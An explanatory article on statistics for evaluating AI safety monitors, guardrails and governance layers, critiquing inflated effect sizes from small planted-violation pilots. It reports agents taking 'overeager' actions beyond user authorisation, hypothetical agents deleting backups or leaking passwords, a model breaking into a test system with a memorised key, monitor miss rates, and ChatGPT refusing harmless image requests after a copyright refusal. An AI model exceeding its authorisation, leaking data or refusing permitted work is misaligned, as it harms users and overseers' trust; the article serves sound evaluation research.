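# Small synthetic pilot studies and inflated effect sizes in evaluations of AI safety tools

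## How safety tools are tested on planted violations, and what the reported numbers mean

Companies and researchers are building tools to keep AI systems within their rules. A monitor watches an AI agent, which is a language model that can act by running commands or sending messages, and flags actions that look dangerous. A guardrail checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks anything that breaks a policy. Auditing aids help people search records of a model's behaviour for faults, and governance layers enforce rules on systems of several agents. Before anyone relies on such a tool, its developers have to show that it catches violations. Their first evidence usually comes from a pilot study, a small study that tests whether a method works at all and prepares for a larger one.

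In many of these pilots, the developers write a few dozen test cases, each a distinct scenario, prompt or program on which to try the tool. They put a rule violation in each case, so that they know the right answer, and then count how many the tool finds. These are planted violations, sometimes called "seeded" or "injected". A natural violation is one that arose without anyone planting it. The reported results are often very strong, with nearly every violation caught, an effect size several times what statisticians call large, and a tiny p-value. These figures can be calculated correctly and still support much less than a reader would suppose.

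Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a developer has built a monitor for coding agents. To test it, she writes 30 short records of an agent at work, each with one planted violation. In one, the agent deletes a backup that its user told it to keep; in another, it copies a password into a public file. She also needs a baseline to compare the monitor with, which could be no monitor at all, a trivial rule or a serious competing tool. She picks a trivial rule that searches for a short list of dangerous commands. The baseline catches 3 of the 30 violations and the monitor catches 29.

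### Why evaluators plant violations

Safety tools are tested on planted violations mostly because real ones are scarce. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether the company's coding agent may carry out an action without asking the user. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, but had only 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. Such a case can be collected only if the agent attempts something dangerous in a real session and somebody captures and labels it. To test the classifier on another danger, leaking data to outsiders, Anthropic generated 1,000 artificial attempts.

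*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes scanners, language models that read the transcripts of benchmark runs and look for flaws in the benchmark, such as an answer left where the tested model could read it. Ordinary transcripts held few clear violations, so the team made synthetic ones for developing the scanners. They kept these out of the final test, so people had to find real violations by reading transcripts. A usable estimate of how many violations a scanner catches requires about 100 confirmed violations, and if one transcript in ten contains one, people must read about 1,000 transcripts. The team oversampled transcripts that the scanners had flagged and still had trouble reaching 100.

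Even when real violations are scarce, developers can sometimes test a tool without planting any. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) built guardrails for two financial applications at JPMorgan Chase. They lacked violating examples, so they generated hundreds for training, but they tested only on real user queries labeled by humans: 114 of 581 were unsafe for one guardrail, and 46 of 200 for the other. This is feasible for a chatbot with a large log of user queries, but much harder for a monitor meant to catch an agent that quietly deletes backups.

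The other reason for planting violations is that people disagree about what counts as one. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety scenarios for agents, pairs of annotators marked 160 complete records of agents at work as safe or unsafe. The two annotators for a record agreed in 128 cases, or 80%. A language model acting as judge matched the individual human labels 78% of the time, so it disagreed with people about as often as they disagreed with each other. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) explains that annotators may misunderstand the task, hold different views of what is harmful, or work from a policy whose wording leaves a gap. For example, a ban on "offensive language" may leave unclear whether a quotation in a lesson is covered. In one case from Mohl's team, a model broke into a test system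 with a secret key that it apparently remembered from its training data. Neither the scanners nor the human grader could determine with certainty whether this was a violation or a fair use of public knowledge.

An evaluator who plants a blatant breach avoids most of these arguments, because she decided the label when she wrote the case. Some of them return when the agent's own conduct is being tested. Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, tested 19 models in a simulated company on 41 test cases, running each model three times on each case, for a total of 2,337 runs. Code computed the correct answers in advance, but situations still arose that nobody had foreseen. For example, a model may tell a customer that a record is updated in the same step in which it sends the update, before the system refuses the change. The team ruled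 that this is not a false claim, but that reporting an action the model never tried is. After producing a first version of the results, the team made rulings that reclassified 33 runs as violations and raised Claude Opus 5.5's violation rate from 17% to 22%. The top four models in the final ranking are within two points of each other.

### Detection and false alarms

The detection rate is the share of violations that a tool flags. In the invented pilot, the monitor flags 29 of 30 violations (97%) and the baseline flags 3 of 30 (10%).

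The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the tool flags. This pilot can't measure it, because all 30 cases contain a violation. A program that flags everything would catch all 30 and score higher than the monitor, which caught 29. Suppose the developer adds 30 harmless records and the monitor flags 6 of them. Its false-alarm rate is then 20%, and its precision, the share of its flags that are real violations, is 29/35, or 83%. That precision depends on half of the cases being violations. If one action in a hundred were a violation, then at the same rates the monitor would catch about 97 of the 100 violations among 10,000 actions and raise 1,980 false alarms, for a precision below 5%.

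Sadon and colleagues include "safe twins", tasks that look just like the risky ones but in which the requested action is proper, so that a model cannot score well by refusing everything. Anthropic's figures show how much a detection rate can depend on the false alarms a developer will accept. The classifier's fast first stage missed 6.6% of real overeager actions and flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding a slower second stage that re-examines whatever the first has flagged cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

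### Cohen's d on a scale of zeros and ones

An effect size expresses how large a difference is. The one that turns up most often in these pilots is Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the usual formula:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s, where s = √{ [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) }

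Here M₁ and M₂ are the means of the two groups, s₁ and s₂ their standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of observations. By a convention from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Lakens calls these values arbitrary and advises comparing an effect with others in the same literature.

Applying the formula to the pilot means coding each catch as 1 and each miss as 0, so the group means are the detection rates, 0.9667 for the monitor and 0.1000 for the baseline. The variances are 0.0333 and 0.0931, which average 0.0632. The square root of that average is 0.2514, so d = 0.8667/0.2514, or about 3.4, more than four times the threshold for a "large" effect.

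The effect size divides the difference between two groups by the spread within them. Scores on an exam or a blood test vary within each group, however far apart the groups are. When each result is a zero or a one, the spread depends on the detection rate and approaches zero as that rate nears 0% or 100%. If a tool catches nearly everything and the baseline catches nearly nothing, the difference is therefore divided by a number close to zero, and the effect size becomes very large. The table recomputes the pilot's results with a few more or fewer catches. The last column gives the p-value, which the next part explains.

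| Monitor catches | Baseline catches | Difference in detection rate | Cohen's d | Fisher's exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 83 points | 3.0 | 3.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 29 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 87 points | 3.4 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 90 points | 4.2 | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 30 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 93 points | 5.2 | 8.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 97 points | 7.5 | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 100 points | no finite value | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

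One more catch by the monitor would raise d from 3.4 to 4.2, and that increase of 0.8 is itself the usual threshold for a "large" effect. A program that flags everything would also have a d of 4.2 against this baseline. If the monitor caught all 30 violations and the baseline caught none, neither group's results would vary, and the formula would divide by zero.

The value of d also depends on the formula. Both tools processed the same 30 cases, and for such paired data Lakens describes a version of d that divides the average difference by the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences. This version gives 2.5 if the monitor caught everything the baseline caught, and 2.0 if the monitor's single miss was one of the baseline's three catches. An author could therefore report d as 3.4, 2.5 or 2.0 for the same two totals. Small samples also bias d upwards, but the standard correction lowers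 it by only about 1% here, so it does not fix the instability.

### p-values, confidence intervals and power

A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those seen, if there were no difference at all. Fisher's exact test is the usual way to calculate it for small tables of counts. In the pilot, the two tools gave 60 verdicts in total, 32 catches and 28 misses. If it made no difference which tool gave a verdict, any 30 of the 60 would be equally likely to be the monitor's. There are about 1.18 × 10¹⁷ ways to pick 30 verdicts from 60, and only 139,376 of them include at least 29 catches. Dividing the second number by the first, then doubling the result to allow for an equally lopsided outcome in the baseline's favour, gives p = 2.4 × 10⁻¹², or about two in a trillion.

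This calculation treats the verdicts as two separate groups of 30. An exact test for paired data uses only the cases on which the tools disagreed. If there were 26 of these, all in the monitor's favour, p is the chance that 26 tosses of a fair coin all land on the same side, or 3 × 10⁻⁸. That is still tiny, but it is more than ten thousand times larger than the p-value from Fisher's test.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a p-value tests every assumption behind the calculation at once, including the assumption that nobody chose what to present after looking at the results. A very small p-value indicates that at least one assumption is wrong, but not which one. The tools may differ, but it may also be that the 30 cases are really five scenarios in six wordings each, or that the developer rewrote a few cases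 after watching her monitor miss them.

A confidence interval gives more information about the size of an effect. It is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. The exact 95% interval is 83% to 99.9% for the monitor's 29 of 30 and 2% to 27% for the baseline's 3 of 30. The observed difference of 87 points has an interval of roughly 66 to 94 points, assuming the groups are independent. Even if the monitor had caught all 30 violations, its true detection rate could be below 100%. This uncertainty also affects d. With the baseline held at 10%, d would be 2.1 if the monitor's true detection rate were 83% and 4.2 if it were 99.9%.

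The 95% is how often the method's intervals would contain the true value over many repetitions. Greenland and colleagues stress that this rate holds only if the method's assumptions do, and that it is not the probability that this particular interval contains the true value. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of how people interpret such results, reports that intervals lead to fewer mistakes than significance tests, though many readers still overstate certainty.

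Power is the probability that a study of a given size finds a real difference of a given size statistically significant, which by convention means a p-value of 0.05 or less. Lakens gives 0.80 as the generally accepted minimum. If the monitor really catches 97% of such violations and the keyword search 10%, 30 cases give a power of almost 1, so the small sample alone is a weak objection. Power is much lower against a stronger rival. If the rival really catches 80% and the monitor 90%, the monitor misses half as many violations, but a study with 30 cases for each tool has a power of only about 0.19 by the usual normal approximation, and less with Fisher's test. About four in five such studies would miss the improvement, and those that found it would tend to exaggerate it.

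### Any difference, how large, and for which cases

Someone deciding whether to use the monitor needs to know whether it differs from the baseline, how large the difference is, and whether the difference holds for cases that nobody planted. The p-value bears only on the first question. Wasserstein and Lazar's *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, which the American Statistical Association adopted in 2016, states as one of its principles that a p-value does not measure the size of an effect or the importance of a result. A tool that catches 52% of violations where its baseline catches 50% would also reach the pilot's p-value of two in a trillion if each were tested on about 61,000 cases. Hardly anybody expects a purpose-built monitor to do no better than a short list of commands, so it was never much in doubt that the pilot would find some difference.

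The two detection rates, with their intervals, show the size of the difference better than d does. How much that difference matters depends on the baseline. A tool that beats a keyword search by 87 percentage points may be no better than the monitor a company already uses.

No calculation on these 30 cases can show whether the result carries over to natural violations. The interval from 83% to 99.9% describes further cases that the same developer would write in the same way, knowing what her monitor looks for. Anthropic reports results on both synthetic and real cases for one classifier, which missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real overeager actions. These rates are not directly comparable, because the two sets contain different kinds of misconduct and 52 cases leave an interval of about 8% to 30% around the higher figure. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest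 number". In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Someone writing planted cases could easily leave out that sort of ambiguity, because they want the right answer to be clear.

Using a language model to write the planted violations introduces another bias. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three leading models each write a translation test and grade all three models on it. Each model scored highest on its own test, even though the instructions required varied topics and styles. Part of this advantage came from the grading, but some appeared to come from the texts themselves, since a smaller bias in the same direction remained when an independent metric did the scoring. Translating from languages such as Bemba and Aymara is very different from detecting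 a deleted backup, and Xu and colleagues expect the effect to be weaker where models write more varied text. Still, a developer who uses the same model to write the violations and run the monitor should expect some inflation in the monitor's score.

How an evaluator mixes planted and real material can also reveal which cases are violations. While generating their training data, Lakara and colleagues used a second model to tell synthetic queries from real ones. All the synthetic queries were attacks and all the real ones were harmless, and when the team tried to improve the model's instructions, the model began sorting harmful queries from safe ones instead. Conversely, if every violation in a test is synthetic and every harmless case comes from real logs, a monitor can score well by recognising synthetic text. Adding more cases made the same way would not expose this problem. With 3,000 of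 them, the developer would get a much narrower interval around the detection rate, but it would still be a rate for violations she had written herself.

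## A governance layer tested in five simulated runs: Cohen's d of 4.9 to 10.7

In *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) tested a governance layer on a simulated population and reported values of Cohen's d from 4.9 to 10.7. They wrote both the violations in the simulation and the equations that determined how much harm those violations did. For comparison, Møller and Jennions collected 136 standardized differences from 21 ecological meta-analyses, which averaged 0.72 and reached a maximum of 3.4, according to *Simulation study of estimating between-study variance and overall effect in meta-analysis* (2019).

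### Eighty agents and three ways of choosing a message

The simulation has 80 agents on a network in which a few agents, the hubs, have many connections and most have few. The agents are numerical, and an equation gives each one a probability of cooperating at each of 100 time steps. Every ten steps, a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, receives a summary of the population and generates a policy for persuading agents to cooperate, which specifies a theme, an intensity and a type of claim. The program adds variants of this policy and some manipulative alternatives, making six candidates in total.

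The manipulative candidates are the planted violations. The rules forbid appeals to fear, exaggerated or misleading claims, and any intensity above 0.80. According to the paper, 70% of candidates break the rules by design. But in the run whose log it describes, the governance layer rejected 23 of 60 candidates (38%), so the 70% is probably the chance that each slot set aside for a violation is given one.

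Three regimes select messages from this pool. The unconstrained regime picks the message expected to raise cooperation most, and in the logged run it picked a fear-themed message all ten times. Simple filtering, labeled "naive" in the paper, discards messages that break the rules and picks the most intense one left. The governed regime discards the same messages, then picks one by weighing cooperation against manipulation risk and pressure on autonomy. It also reduces the dose that agents receive and makes the effect fade faster.

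De Curtò and de Zarzà judge the regimes by an Ethical Cooperation Score, C × A × I × F, where C is the share of agents cooperating, A is autonomy, I is the integrity of the information agents receive, and F is fairness between hubs and other agents. They ran each regime with five random seeds (the numbers that start a simulator's random draws), for 15 runs in all. The table shows averages over seeds. The implied spread is the difference divided by d, and the last column applies a correction explained below.

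| Measure | Governed | Unconstrained | Difference | Reported d | Implied spread | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite score | 0.737 | 0.650 | 0.087 | 4.9 | 0.018 | 4.4 |
| Autonomy | 0.989 | 0.892 | 0.097 | 10.7 | 0.009 | 9.7 |
| Integrity | 0.997 | 0.965 | 0.032 | 10.0 | 0.003 | 9.0 |
| Fairness | 0.983 | 0.879 | 0.104 | 7.9 | 0.013 | 7.1 |

### The spread between seeds

Autonomy rises by 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1. A Cohen's d of 10.7 for that change implies a pooled standard deviation of 0.097/10.7, or about 0.009. Integrity changes only a third as much as fairness but has a larger d because its standard deviation is about a quarter as large.

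These spreads are small because the runs are nearly identical. A new seed changes the agents' starting traits and the random draws during the run, while the equations, the kind of network and the language model stay the same. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a related problem in machine learning, where experiments with fixed seeds gave precise estimates for one arbitrary configuration instead of an average over the configurations that mattered. De Curtò and de Zarzà did vary the seed, but the denominator of d still leaves out the differences in models, tasks, users and attackers that real deployments would have.

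The number of simulated agents also affects the denominator of d. In the run with seed 0, governed cooperation averaged 0.770 and fluctuated from step to step with a standard deviation of 0.049. If 80 agents each cooperate independently with probability 0.77, chance alone produces a standard deviation of √(0.77 × 0.23/80), or 0.047. With 800 agents, it would be about 0.015. Simulating more agents under the same governance could therefore make the results steadier and d larger.

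Cohen's d changes a great deal when the difference in means is divided by another measure of spread from the same study. Using the fluctuation over the last 15 steps of the seed 0 run, also reported in the paper, gives a d of 1.9 for the composite score instead of 4.9. For autonomy, it gives about 20 instead of 10.7, because autonomy hardly fluctuates within a run.

The reported d of 10.7 is also hard to reconcile with the paper's bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the five results many times to measure how much their average varies. The interval for unconstrained autonomy, 0.877 to 0.905, suggests a standard deviation of about 0.018 between seeds, compared with roughly 0.001 in the governed regime. Pooling the two gives a standard deviation of 0.013 and a d of about 7.7. The same calculation for the other three measures gives values close to those reported.

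Governance lowers cooperation from 0.860 to 0.761. De Curtò and de Zarzà give no d for this drop, but the intervals imply one of about 7.5 in favour of the unconstrained regime. They call the drop "modest" and the gains on the other measures "overwhelming". In raw terms, the drop is about as large as the gain in autonomy.

### Correcting d and putting an interval around it

The standard small-sample correction, known as Hedges' g, multiplies d by a factor slightly below 1. With N observations in total, the usual approximation, as given in *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025), is:

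g = d × [1 − 3/(4N − 9)]

With ten runs, the correction factor is 28/31, or 0.903, which reduces the composite score's effect size from 4.9 to 4.4. The exact factor, given with gamma functions in *Simulations for Meta-analysis of Magnitude Measures* (2023), is also 0.903 to three decimals. The reduction is about 10% here, compared with 1% in the 30-case pilot, and the corrected effect is still enormous.

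The sampling uncertainty is larger than that. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses a common formula for the standard error of d, with n₁ and n₀ the sizes of the two groups:

SE = √{ (n₁ + n₀)/(n₁n₀) + d²/[2(n₁ + n₀)] }

For d = 4.9 with five runs on each side, the standard error is √(0.4 + 1.2), or about 1.27. The 95% interval is therefore 4.9 ± 1.96 × 1.27, or 2.4 to 7.4. *Effect sizes of the differences between means without assuming the variance equality* (2019) describes a more exact method, which uses the noncentral t distribution to find the smallest and largest true effects under which the observed result would not be surprising. This method gives an interval of about 2.2 to 7.5.

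Both calculations assume normally distributed results with equal spread in the two groups. The composite score varied more than twice as much between unconstrained runs as between governed ones, so neither interval is very trustworthy. Even so, the whole interval lies above 2.0, the threshold for "huge" on an extended version of Cohen's scale. Running more seeds would show whether d is nearer 3 or 7, but d would still be measured against the spread between seeds of this one simulator.

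### How much the equations decide

De Curtò and de Zarzà set out the two equations that connect governance to the results. The first gives an agent's probability of cooperating:

P(cooperate) = σ(−0.25 + 2.1p + 0.85es)

Here p is the agent's inclination to cooperate, e its accumulated exposure to persuasive messages and s its susceptibility to them. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The second equation defines autonomy for the whole population:

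A = 1 − 0.18 × (the average of e × s over all agents), limited to between 0 and 1

More exposure therefore means more cooperation and less autonomy, by definition. The governed regime multiplies the exposure from each message by 0.70 and raises the rate at which exposure fades from 0.06 to 0.09. If exposure fades in proportion to its level, its long-run average is proportional to the exposure from each message divided by the fading rate. Governance would then cut average exposure to 0.70 × 0.06/0.09, or 47% of its ungoverned level, even if both regimes chose identical messages.

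Average exposure alone is enough to roughly reproduce the autonomy results. For seed 0, average exposure was 1.235 in the unconstrained regime, 0.370 with simple filtering and 0.135 under governance. Agents' average susceptibility was set at 0.55. Putting these numbers into the second equation gives autonomy of 0.878, 0.963 and 0.987, compared with 0.867, 0.960 and 0.985 in the simulation.

The paper acknowledges that lower exposure "propagates mechanistically" to autonomy. The simulation shows how several rules combine, for instance how much exposure builds up at the hubs when every message targets them. But it was bound to show that governance protects autonomy, because the program reduces exposure and then scores autonomy by how low exposure is. The model assumes that people or AI agents lose autonomy in this way, so its output cannot test that assumption.

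Ecologists have argued about the same practice. In *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, White, Rassweiler and colleagues point out that a programmer who gives two simulations different rules already knows that the hypothesis of no difference is false. Their main example is a rocky reef model, in which researchers ran 8,000 simulations to compare three descriptions of how lobsters hunt. The p-value was tiny, yet the researchers concluded that the choice of description had little effect on the reef. White and colleagues recommend reporting the size of a difference and deciding beforehand what size would matter.

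### The smallest p-value five seeds can give

De Curtò and de Zarzà compared the regimes with the Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the rank order of the results. Every governed run beat every unconstrained run on the composite score, autonomy, integrity and fairness. If the regimes did not differ, each of the 252 possible sets of five runs from the ten would be equally likely to fill the top five places. Only one of those sets contains all the governed runs. Counting the opposite outcome as well gives p = 2/252, or 0.0079.

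A rank test with five runs on each side cannot give a two-sided p-value below about 0.008, however far apart the groups are. The authors made 15 comparisons and applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons to allow for the extra chances of a false positive. The corrected value is 0.12, above the usual limit of 0.05. Krzywinski and Altman (2014) warn in *Nonparametric tests* that rank tests on small samples can make significance impossible. The table shows the smallest p-value for other numbers of runs.

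| Seeds per regime | Smallest two-sided p | After correction for 15 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.0079 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.0022 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 20 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

With one more seed per regime, complete separation between regimes would have passed the corrected significance threshold. With twenty seeds per regime, it would have given a p-value of about one in seventy billion, but readers would have learned almost nothing new about governance. De Curtò and de Zarzà state plainly that significance did not survive correction and that this was to be expected with five runs. They then rely on d as their main measure, although it depends just as heavily on how the simulator was set up.

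The test also treats the runs as unrelated, even though every regime was run with the same seeds, 0 to 4. A paired test would compare governed seed 0 with unconstrained seed 0, and so on. According to GraphPad, which makes statistical software, the usual paired rank test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.062 with five pairs, so it would have missed 0.05 even without correction.

### Against a simple filter

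The unconstrained regime is a weak baseline because it has no rules and picks the candidate most likely to raise cooperation from a pool designed to include effective manipulation. The governed regime's advantage nearly disappears against simple filtering, which the paper also tests. The composite score is 0.737 for the governed regime and 0.726 for the filter, so filtering alone achieves about 87% of the governed regime's gain over having no rules.

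For this comparison, de Curtò and de Zarzà report d = 1.0 and p = 0.22. The p-value corresponds to a governed run beating a filtered run in 19 of the 25 possible pairings. By the formula above, the 95% interval for d runs from about −0.3 to 2.3, so five seeds are too few to distinguish a slight disadvantage from a "huge" benefit. De Curtò and de Zarzà do report that the governed regime scored higher within every seed. Their abstract nevertheless states that this comparison "confirms that hard constraints alone are insufficient", citing only the seed 0 scores of 0.741 and 0.733.

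The paper describes the comparison as isolating the step in which the governed regime weighs the remaining messages, but it probably tests more than that. Weighing them lowered the average intensity of the chosen messages from 0.640 to 0.570, or 11%, but exposure was 2.7 times as high under simple filtering. A difference that large suggests that the filter ran without the reduced dose and faster fading. If so, some of the small gain comes from those two settings, and a filter with a weaker dose could have produced some of it too. A single intensity threshold might even have been enough for the filter, since all 23 rejected candidates in the logged run exceeded the limit.

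The paper also includes a sensitivity sweep that varied four settings one at a time, including how fast exposure fades and how inclined agents are to cooperate. The governed regime's composite score stayed between 0.718 and 0.762, and the paper reports that the three regimes kept their order at every value tested. It acknowledges that changing one setting at a time misses interactions, and that the results come from one language model and one kind of network.

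The sweep left out the settings that most directly favour governance: the 0.70 multiplier, the extra fading of 0.03 and the 0.18 in the definition of autonomy. Replacing 0.18 with 0.09 and recomputing the composite from the five-seed averages cuts governance's lead over the unconstrained regime from 0.087 to about 0.052, and its lead over simple filtering from 0.011 to about 0.002. The study gives no evidence on whether 0.18 or 0.09 is closer to the truth for real agents.

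### A second simulator reverses the autonomy result

A follow-up, *Ethical Coordination of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (de Curtò, de Zarzà and Calafate, 2026), used 30 agents that consult a language model. Each agent still starts from a calculated probability of cooperating. When an agent receives a message, the language model takes on that agent's personality and rates how far the message shifts its willingness to cooperate. The shift can be negative if the message seems manipulative.

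Over five seeds, autonomy averaged 0.725 in the governed regime and 0.842 in the unconstrained one, for a d of −3.15, compared with +10.7 in the first simulator. The definition of autonomy had also changed. The new one subtracts 0.35 times the rate at which messages persuade agents and 0.15 times the rate at which they backfire. Unconstrained messages often backfired, which lowers the autonomy score less than persuasion does. The sign of the effect therefore depends on how the simulator represents people's reactions and on the definition of autonomy, and the narrow spread between seeds in the first study did not reveal this.

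De Curtò and colleagues also repeated the comparison with five different language models. The governed composite score had a standard deviation of 0.029 across the models, while their bootstrap interval implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.015 across seeds of a single model. They ran each model once, so the 0.029 includes some seed noise, but changing the model clearly adds variation that repeated seeds of one model would miss.

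In the new simulator, d was still 8.68 for the composite score and 10.09 for integrity. Any misleading message sets integrity to zero, which also sets the composite to zero because it is the product of four components. To test whether this formula created the result, the paper also averaged the components, which widened the gap between the governed and unconstrained regimes from 0.153 to 0.210. Leaving integrity out put the unconstrained regime ahead by 0.012. The paper argues that integrity should not be left out, because honesty is part of what makes cooperation ethical. That is a reasonable value judgment, but it means the governed regime's advantage comes from a rule forbidding it to send misleading messages, which the unconstrained regime is allowed to send.

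The follow-up is much more careful about effect sizes than the first study. De Curtò and colleagues write that their largest values "should not be read as ordinary behavioural effect sizes", because the near-automatic integrity rule leaves very little variation to divide by. They direct readers to the raw differences and to a rank-based measure. They also find that the full governance layer has no benefit over simple filtering (0.163 against 0.167), and conclude that the hard rules account for most of the effect.

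The paper does claim an advantage on secondary risks. In a separate test on 2,000 artificial pools of candidate messages, the messages chosen by the full layer had an average manipulation risk of 0.00, compared with 0.30 for simple filtering and 0.65 for an imitation of a safety classifier. But the full layer chooses messages by a formula that already penalises the features counted as risky, so this measure favours it.

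One difference in the corrected p-values arises only because the follow-up corrects for six comparisons, while the first study corrected for 15. Complete separation on autonomy, with the same uncorrected p-value of 0.0079, therefore has a corrected p-value of 0.048 in the follow-up and counts as significant.

### When to report d and when to report the raw difference

Standardizing helps when studies measure the same outcome on different scales, as *Effect Estimates, Effect Sizes, Confidence Intervals, and P-values* explains for biomedical research. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* recommends raw differences in most cases but says standardized ones can be useful when readers have no feel for the unit, such as a psychological survey score. The American Psychological Association, quoted in the University of Melbourne's *What is an effect size?*, also usually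 prefers raw differences when the units mean something in practice.

In the first study, an average of about 61 of the 80 agents cooperated under governance and 69 without it, which is easier to picture than a d of 7.5. Standardizing doesn't help much with the composite score either, even though that score has no natural unit. A d is informative only if readers know the variation it is measured against, as a teacher might know how much exam scores vary among pupils. Few people have any sense of how much an Ethical Cooperation Score varies between random seeds.

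A company deciding whether to install the governance layer would find it useful to compare the gain with how much this score varies between real deployments, but nobody has measured that variation. If the standard deviation across deployments were 0.1, the 0.087 gain would be a d of about 0.9, and the gain over simple filtering would be a d of about 0.1.

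## Forty chat sessions and a minute p-value: when an extreme effect is said to justify a small sample

De Curtò and de Zarzà ran five simulations per regime and relied on the size of the effect. In *The Violation State*, DeVilling (2026) argues openly that an extreme effect justifies a small sample. The study examines a safety behaviour of ChatGPT, but a monitor's developer could make the same argument after any pilot with a near-perfect score.

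### Thirty sessions with a trigger and ten without

On 14 November 2025, DeVilling opened 40 new chats in ChatGPT's web interface, which then ran GPT-5.1. In 30 of them, DeVilling uploaded a watermarked photo from a property listing and asked ChatGPT to remove the white text. ChatGPT refused, as OpenAI's policies require. DeVilling then asked for a clean recreation of the room, which ChatGPT also refused. Next, DeVilling made five harmless requests, always in the same order: pictures of a kitchen, a bedroom, an abstract pattern and a coffee cup, then a Python function for calculating mortgage payments. The other ten chats were controls and contained only the harmless requests.

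ChatGPT refused 116 of the 120 picture requests in the triggered sessions and none of the 40 in the control sessions. It wrote the Python function every time, so the block applied only to images. The four pictures that got through came from four different sessions.

DeVilling worked by hand in the web interface, and so tested the product that people actually use. DeVilling also published the transcripts and listed the study's limits, including its reliance on one model, one interface, four kinds of picture and one person to classify the replies.

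The paper reports three successful pictures in one place and four in others, and its breakdown by time adds up to 117 refusals. A difference of one refusal hardly affects the main comparison. The breakdown by time is weaker support for DeVilling's suggestion that the block doesn't fade, because it covers all 120 requests even though DeVilling did not record times systematically in the first 20 sessions. ChatGPT refused 27 of the 28 requests made more than five minutes after the trigger. Even if all 28 were independent, the 95% interval for the refusal rate is 82% to 99.9%, so some fading is possible.

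### The same chats, two p-values

DeVilling applied Fisher's exact test to the picture requests, comparing 116 of 120 with 0 of 40, and reported p < 0.0001. The exact p-value is 1.6 × 10⁻³³.

The test can also compare whole sessions. Every triggered session contained at least one refused picture, and no control session did. There are 847,660,528 ways to choose 10 control sessions from 40, and only one selects the ten without a refusal, so the p-value is about 1 in 848 million. By a stricter measure, ChatGPT refused all four pictures in 26 of the 30 triggered sessions.

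| What counts as one observation | Triggered | Control | Fisher's exact p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A session, with at least one picture refused | 30 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| A session, with all four pictures refused | 26 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| A picture request | 116 of 120 | 0 of 40 | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ |

All three rows describe the same 40 chats. The last p-value is about 10²⁴ times smaller than the first because it was calculated as if each of the 160 requests could have been in either group independently of the others. But the four requests in a session were always in the same group, because DeVilling either uploaded the photo at the start or did not.

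One explanation DeVilling considers is that ChatGPT flags the whole conversation after a copyright refusal. If so, once it has refused the kitchen, its refusals of the bedroom, the pattern and the cup add very little evidence. Yet asking for four more pictures in every chat, with the same refusal rate, would lower the request-level p-value to about 10⁻⁶⁶ without adding any chats.

The choice of unit also changes the confidence intervals, which matter more here than the p-value because every version of the p-value is tiny. DeVilling gives an interval of 0% to 8.8% for refusals in the control group, based on 40 requests. But ten sessions without a refusal are compatible with refusals occurring in up to 31% of ordinary sessions.

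For the effect size, DeVilling uses Cohen's h, a measure for proportions that avoids dividing by a spread close to zero:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The largest possible value is π, or about 3.14. The paper reports 2.91, but the formula gives 2.77 for rates of 96.67% and 0%, though both values are extreme.

### How few sessions would have been enough

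DeVilling calls 40 sessions modest but writes that "the extreme effect size justifies this sample", and calculates that ten sessions per group would give power above 99.9%. The argument holds for testing the hypothesis that the trigger makes no difference. Even four sessions per group could have been enough, since complete separation between the groups would give p = 0.029.

Running three times as many triggered sessions as controls was also reasonable. ChatGPT had never refused a picture in DeVilling's pilot controls, so the extra sessions were used to collect more of the rare triggered cases in which it didn't refuse. There were still too few of these cases to explain why they occurred, and DeVilling proposes a replication with more than 100 sessions to find out.

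A few clear cases are also enough to show that something can happen. A handful of these sessions would have been reason enough to doubt that ChatGPT always judged each picture request on its own.

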